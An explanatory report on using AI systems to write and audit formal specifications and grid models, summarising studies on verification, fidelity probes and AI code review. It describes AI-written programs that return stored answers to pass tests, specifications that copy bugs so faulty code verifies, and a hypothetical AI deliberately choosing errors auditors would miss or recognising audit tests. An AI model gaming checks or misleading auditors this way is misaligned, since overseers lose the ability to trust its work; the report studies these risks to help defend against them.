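Each AI system wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the programs. The most dangerous results are the 185 misled and weak specifications, about 11% of those that Frama-C could read, because the developer would get a valid proof for a program that gives wrong answers. Three-fifths of these were misled, meaning the AI system had copied the bug into the specification.

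GPT-5.5 had the fewest such cases, but also 303 unclear ones, often because its specifications were too complicated for the researchers' method to classify. That method ran each specification on up to 40 test cases. It agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 150 (Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers also turned off the AI systems' extended reasoning, so the systems might do better with it on.

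The incentive to copy is that it makes verification easy. In a further test on 500 correct programs, 22.7% of the AI systems' specifications passed when the systems saw only the code, but only 18.5% passed when they also saw the requirement.

One exercise defines a growing diamond of squares, in which each new diamond adds all the squares next to the previous one. The program computes the total with the formula *2n(n − 1) + 1*. An AI system given only the code repeated the formula in the specification, and Frama-C passed the program immediately. When the AI system was also given the requirement, its specification described the step-by-step growth. That was closer to what the exercise asked for, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the step-by-step growth and the formula give the same total. If the programmer had forgotten the "+ 1", a specification copied from the code would have left it out too,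 and the program would still have passed.

Feedback from the verifier helped the AI systems, but not consistently. In one version of the test, they wrote specifications from the requirement alone and then revised them, and the share of correct specifications for the faulty programs rose from 25% to 29.5% overall. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse. When a faulty program fails verification, the AI system has to decide whether to change the specification, and it sometimes changes one that was already correct.

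Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which an AI system reasons in ordinary language about whether a program meets its requirement. This is much like an AI decision audit. With correct and faulty programs weighted equally, its average accuracy was 79%, compared with 27% for the best method that used formal specifications. The scoring favored HoarePrompt, which only had to label a faulty program as wrong, while the formal method got credit only if its specification was also faithful. But the formal method also verified only a third of the correct programs, even with GPT-5.5 and several rounds of revision.

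### Errors that help the author

None of these results shows that an AI system wanted a bad program to pass. An honest author will make some mistakes that block good schedules and some that let bad ones through. Dispatchers will complain if the verifier rejects good schedules, but nobody complains about getting a certificate, so people will probably fix the rules that are too strict and miss more of the ones that are too loose.

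Selection can have the same effect without any bad intent. Suppose an AI system writes 20 versions of the grid model, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing an error that lets dangerous but cheap schedules through. The operator keeps the version that gives the cheapest certified schedules. If a faulty version always wins, the chance that she ends up with one is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

Each version was 95% likely to be free of such errors, but choosing by cost favored versions that had them. Training an AI system to get more certificates could have a similar effect.

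Wang, Yuan and colleagues built several defenses against this into AUXSPEC. The AI system wrote the specification before the program, and couldn't change the specification once it had passed the checks. During repairs, the system could edit only the faulty part. In training, it earned nothing for storing the answers to the tests. A test also counted only if it used something the system had written, because otherwise the system could earn credit for tests that were trivially true.

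While the original collection was being built, an AI judge rejected 717 of 3,667 programs that had passed every test. Most were too slow, might never stop on larger inputs or merely repeated the specification, but 15 just returned stored answers.

An AI system that deliberately distorts the model is harder to catch than one that makes honest mistakes, because it can choose errors that auditors are likely to miss. An auditor who catches 80% of honest mistakes might catch none of these, and the operator wouldn't discover this by testing the auditor with ordinary planted mistakes. The studies here don't test deliberate distortion, so they don't show how often it would happen or how well anyone would detect it.

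The operator can at least make it harder. She can have one AI system write the model and another plan the schedules, and freeze the model before planning starts. After a revision, a program can look for schedules that failed under the old version and pass under the new one. Engineers could read a few of those and ask why they are now acceptable. Comparing versions this way would also help with honest errors, though it wouldn't reveal anything missing from both.

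### Asking questions of a specification

AI systems can also help auditors, for example by asking questions about a specification and checking the answers. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) tested this on English specifications of old business software. An AI system reads the code and writes a question with its answer, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000. In a separate call, the AI system answers the question using only the specification. If the code gives a 15% discount and the specification gives 20%, the two contradict each other. If the specification doesn't cover the question, it has a gap.

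The main test used 15 programs from a public credit-card application. At first, the specifications gave the right answer to 59% of 911 questions. An AI system then revised them seven times, using fresh questions each time, and the score on the original 911 rose to 89%. When it revised them by rereading the code without questions, the score reached only 82%.

The improvement eventually stopped because the revisions also broke things. Let *F* be the share of questions that the specification answers correctly, *π* the share of failures that a revision fixes, and *r* the share of correct answers that it spoils. After the revision, the score is

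*(1 − r) · F + π · (1 − F)*

The score *F* stops changing when *F = π/(π + r)*, where *π* is the share of failures the AI system fixes and *r* is the share of correct answers it spoils. In the last revision of 13 of the programs, it fixed 37.3% of the failures and spoiled 2.9% of the correct answers, which puts the balance point at about 93%. The score had already reached that level, so more rounds at the same rates wouldn't have raised it, even though the AI system was still fixing more than a third of the failures.

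People checked parts of the process. An expert with access to AI-prepared assessments found that 119 of 120 reference answers were right. The AI system's verdicts were less reliable, with 93 of 120 correct for the initial specifications and 109 of 120 for the final ones. Five of 30 edits introduced false claims. Specialists also reviewed 24 reported problems and confirmed 15 by majority vote, but agreement among them was low. They often disagreed about whether details of screens and menus belonged in the specification.

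For a private business system, failed questions pointed to 33 of the 43 requirements (77%) that professional analysts had independently flagged. They also pointed to 45% of the requirements that the analysts hadn't flagged. The analysts didn't check everything, so some of those may have had real errors, but an auditor would have a lot of extra reading to do.

This method could help detect differences between an AI system's English description of a grid model and the model's equations. Suppose one line's rating falls from 700 to 650 MW. According to the equations, the station's minimum output rises from 500 to 550 MW, which a calculator can confirm. If someone who has read only the description gets a different answer, the description is wrong or incomplete. Short summaries would need this check most. On another private system, the specifications scored 86%, but a more abstract version scored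 only 43%, mostly because it left things out.

The questions can't show whether the equations are right, because the reference answers come from those same equations. An AI system that writes questions by reading the grid model won't ask about maintenance crews if the model doesn't include them.

### What AI reviewers miss without a reference

An AI assistant might still think of the crews from its general knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested how well AI systems find bugs without a specification. The three small experiments each used five short programs with one planted bug per program, and each AI system reviewed every program five times.

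Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. The second experiment used bugs that break the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of them in every run and another in four runs out of five, but never noticed that a program was using the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. The code looked normal, and Claude raised an irrelevant concern about sorting instead. In an earlier attempt, the programs' descriptions had stated the conventions, so Zietsman removed those statements and started again.

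The third experiment compared Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. One program broke a medical coding rule that certain codes for external causes of injury can't be the main diagnosis. All four systems missed this error in each of their five runs. Another program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Gemini caught the swap every time, while Claude's output in every run described the swapped figures as the official rule.

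Using four AI systems helped less than their individual results suggest. Claude and Codex each missed the bug in 40% of their runs, Gemini in 20% and Amazon Q in 72%. If they had missed bugs independently, all four would have missed the same one only about 2% of the time:

*0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 0.023*

They all missed one of the five bugs every time. Five hand-picked bugs can't give a general rate, and Amazon Q was based on a version of Claude. But the result fits Zietsman's argument that AI reviewers share blind spots when they aren't told what the program is supposed to do.

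Scenarios written in advance caught every bug in all three experiments. Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison was unfair, because whoever wrote the scenarios knew where the bugs were. Another limitation is that a single independent researcher did the work and Claude proposed the design. The experiments are better evidence of what AI reviewers can miss than of how well specifications work.

The grid company's practice of taking lines out for maintenance on weekday afternoons could be even harder to catch than the medical coding rule, which was public. If the practice appears only in an internal schedule, an AI assistant has no reason to suspect it unless somebody gives it the schedule or tells it to ask the maintenance crews.

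### What ARIA wants to build

ARIA has funded research on tools for people who work with AI-written models and has selected teams to do it. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the original plan was for AI assistants to help people write and review world models and specifications. The assistants could also help people look through sample trajectories, which are examples of how events might unfold in the model. Reading these is much like the small decision audits that helped people spot faulty patterns.

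Ammann's larger goal in the 2026 thesis is for a small human team to reliably steer and audit "a much larger agent fleet". The tools should direct people's attention to the decisions that matter most and record where each choice came from. They should also help people state what they know when that knowledge is incomplete or spread across several groups. That could be especially useful for finding omissions, because the crews know when they take lines out of service even if the modelers don't.

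The thesis is a plan and gives no figures on whether auditors find more errors with these tools. The approach assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without people having to trust them blindly, but Ammann leaves open how much they can help, which still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

### What people can check without trusting the assistant

How much an auditor has to trust an assistant depends on what it gives her. A counterexample requires very little trust because she can check it herself. If the assistant says that a certain schedule passes the verifier but overloads a line, she can run the verifier and calculate the load. As with a proof, it doesn't matter who found it. The AUXSPEC reviewers applied the same principle when they required an input to demonstrate each error.

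If the assistant says that it looked for counterexamples and found none, the auditor has much less evidence that she can check. She is relying on the assistant's judgment about where to look and when to stop, so the model audit has become partly an audit of AI judgment.

| What the assistant provides | What the auditor can check | What she has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proof | The kernel can check every step | Nothing about the proof, but she still has to read the statement |
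| A bad schedule that passes | She can run the verifier and judge that one schedule | Nothing about that schedule, but there may be others |
| A plain-language summary | She can compare its answers with results calculated from the equations | That it includes everything important |
| A list of possible omissions | She can look up each one in records or ask the people involved | That the list is long enough |
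| A report that the model has no problems | Only the assistant's record on other models | Its judgment |

When an AI assistant reports that it found no problems, an exhaustive search can give people a way to check that claim. If a grid has 499,500 pairs of lines, a simple program can test the loss of every pair, and the auditor can read that program instead of trusting the assistant. This works for cases the model can describe, but no program can list everything that somebody might have left out of the model.

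The operator can measure how often the assistant notices missing variables by removing known ones, such as air temperature, from old grid models. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such omissions, she would need to test it on about 300 and have it catch them all. Engineers who understand the grid would have to prepare these tests, and the assistant might recognize them as tests.
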